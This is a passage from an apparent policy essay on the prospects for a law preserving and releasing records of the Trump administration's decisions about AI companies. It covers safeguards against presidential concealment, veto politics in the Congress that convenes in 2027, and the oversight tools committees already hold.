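The most durable safeguard would be to send copies of the decision summaries to the congressional intelligence committees as officials write them. A president could not get those copies back by firing anyone, and a committee could at least try to publish them under the House or Senate rules for disclosing classified information.

No wording in a law can compel a president who is willing to break it if neither Congress nor the courts will stop him or her. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the Trump administration of already breaking the law by concealing a surveillance court's criticism of its conduct. This is an advocate's allegation, but the cold case board's dispute with the Justice Department shows that an agency can resist a records law for well over a year.

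### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and will have an interest in the Trump administration's secret dealings with AI companies. Bills to open government files have also often drawn support from both parties, as those on UFOs, cold cases and Epstein did. ClearanceJobs reported that Anna Paulina Luna, the Republican who leads the House task force on declassification, has called releasing old secrets "incredibly important for restoring trust".

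An AI records law would be harder to pass than those bills. President Trump would have to sign a law covering his own officials' recent decisions, whereas the one President Bush signed concerned President Kennedy's assassination 29 years earlier. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Companies would lobby against the clauses on trade secrets. Republicans might also suspect that a Democratic Congress wanted the files for use in the 2028 election. To address that suspicion, sponsors could cover the Biden administration's decisions on the same terms and set the first release for after the election.

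A full board therefore seems unlikely before 2029. A short provision in the annual defense bill that only required agencies to preserve AI decision records would have a better chance of passing, because it would release nothing and cost little. It would be the most urgent part, since agencies could lawfully begin destroying some test records in 2031. Negotiators could still remove it, as they removed the UFO board from the defense bill in 2023.

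Congressional committees can do some of what a records law would do without needing the president's signature. They can ask agencies and companies in writing to keep specific records, subpoena the testing framework, question officials under oath, and refuse to fund programs whose files they have not seen. An early sign of Congress's interest will be whether it keeps the cold case board open past January 2027, when it is due to close, and gives it a way to enforce its votes.
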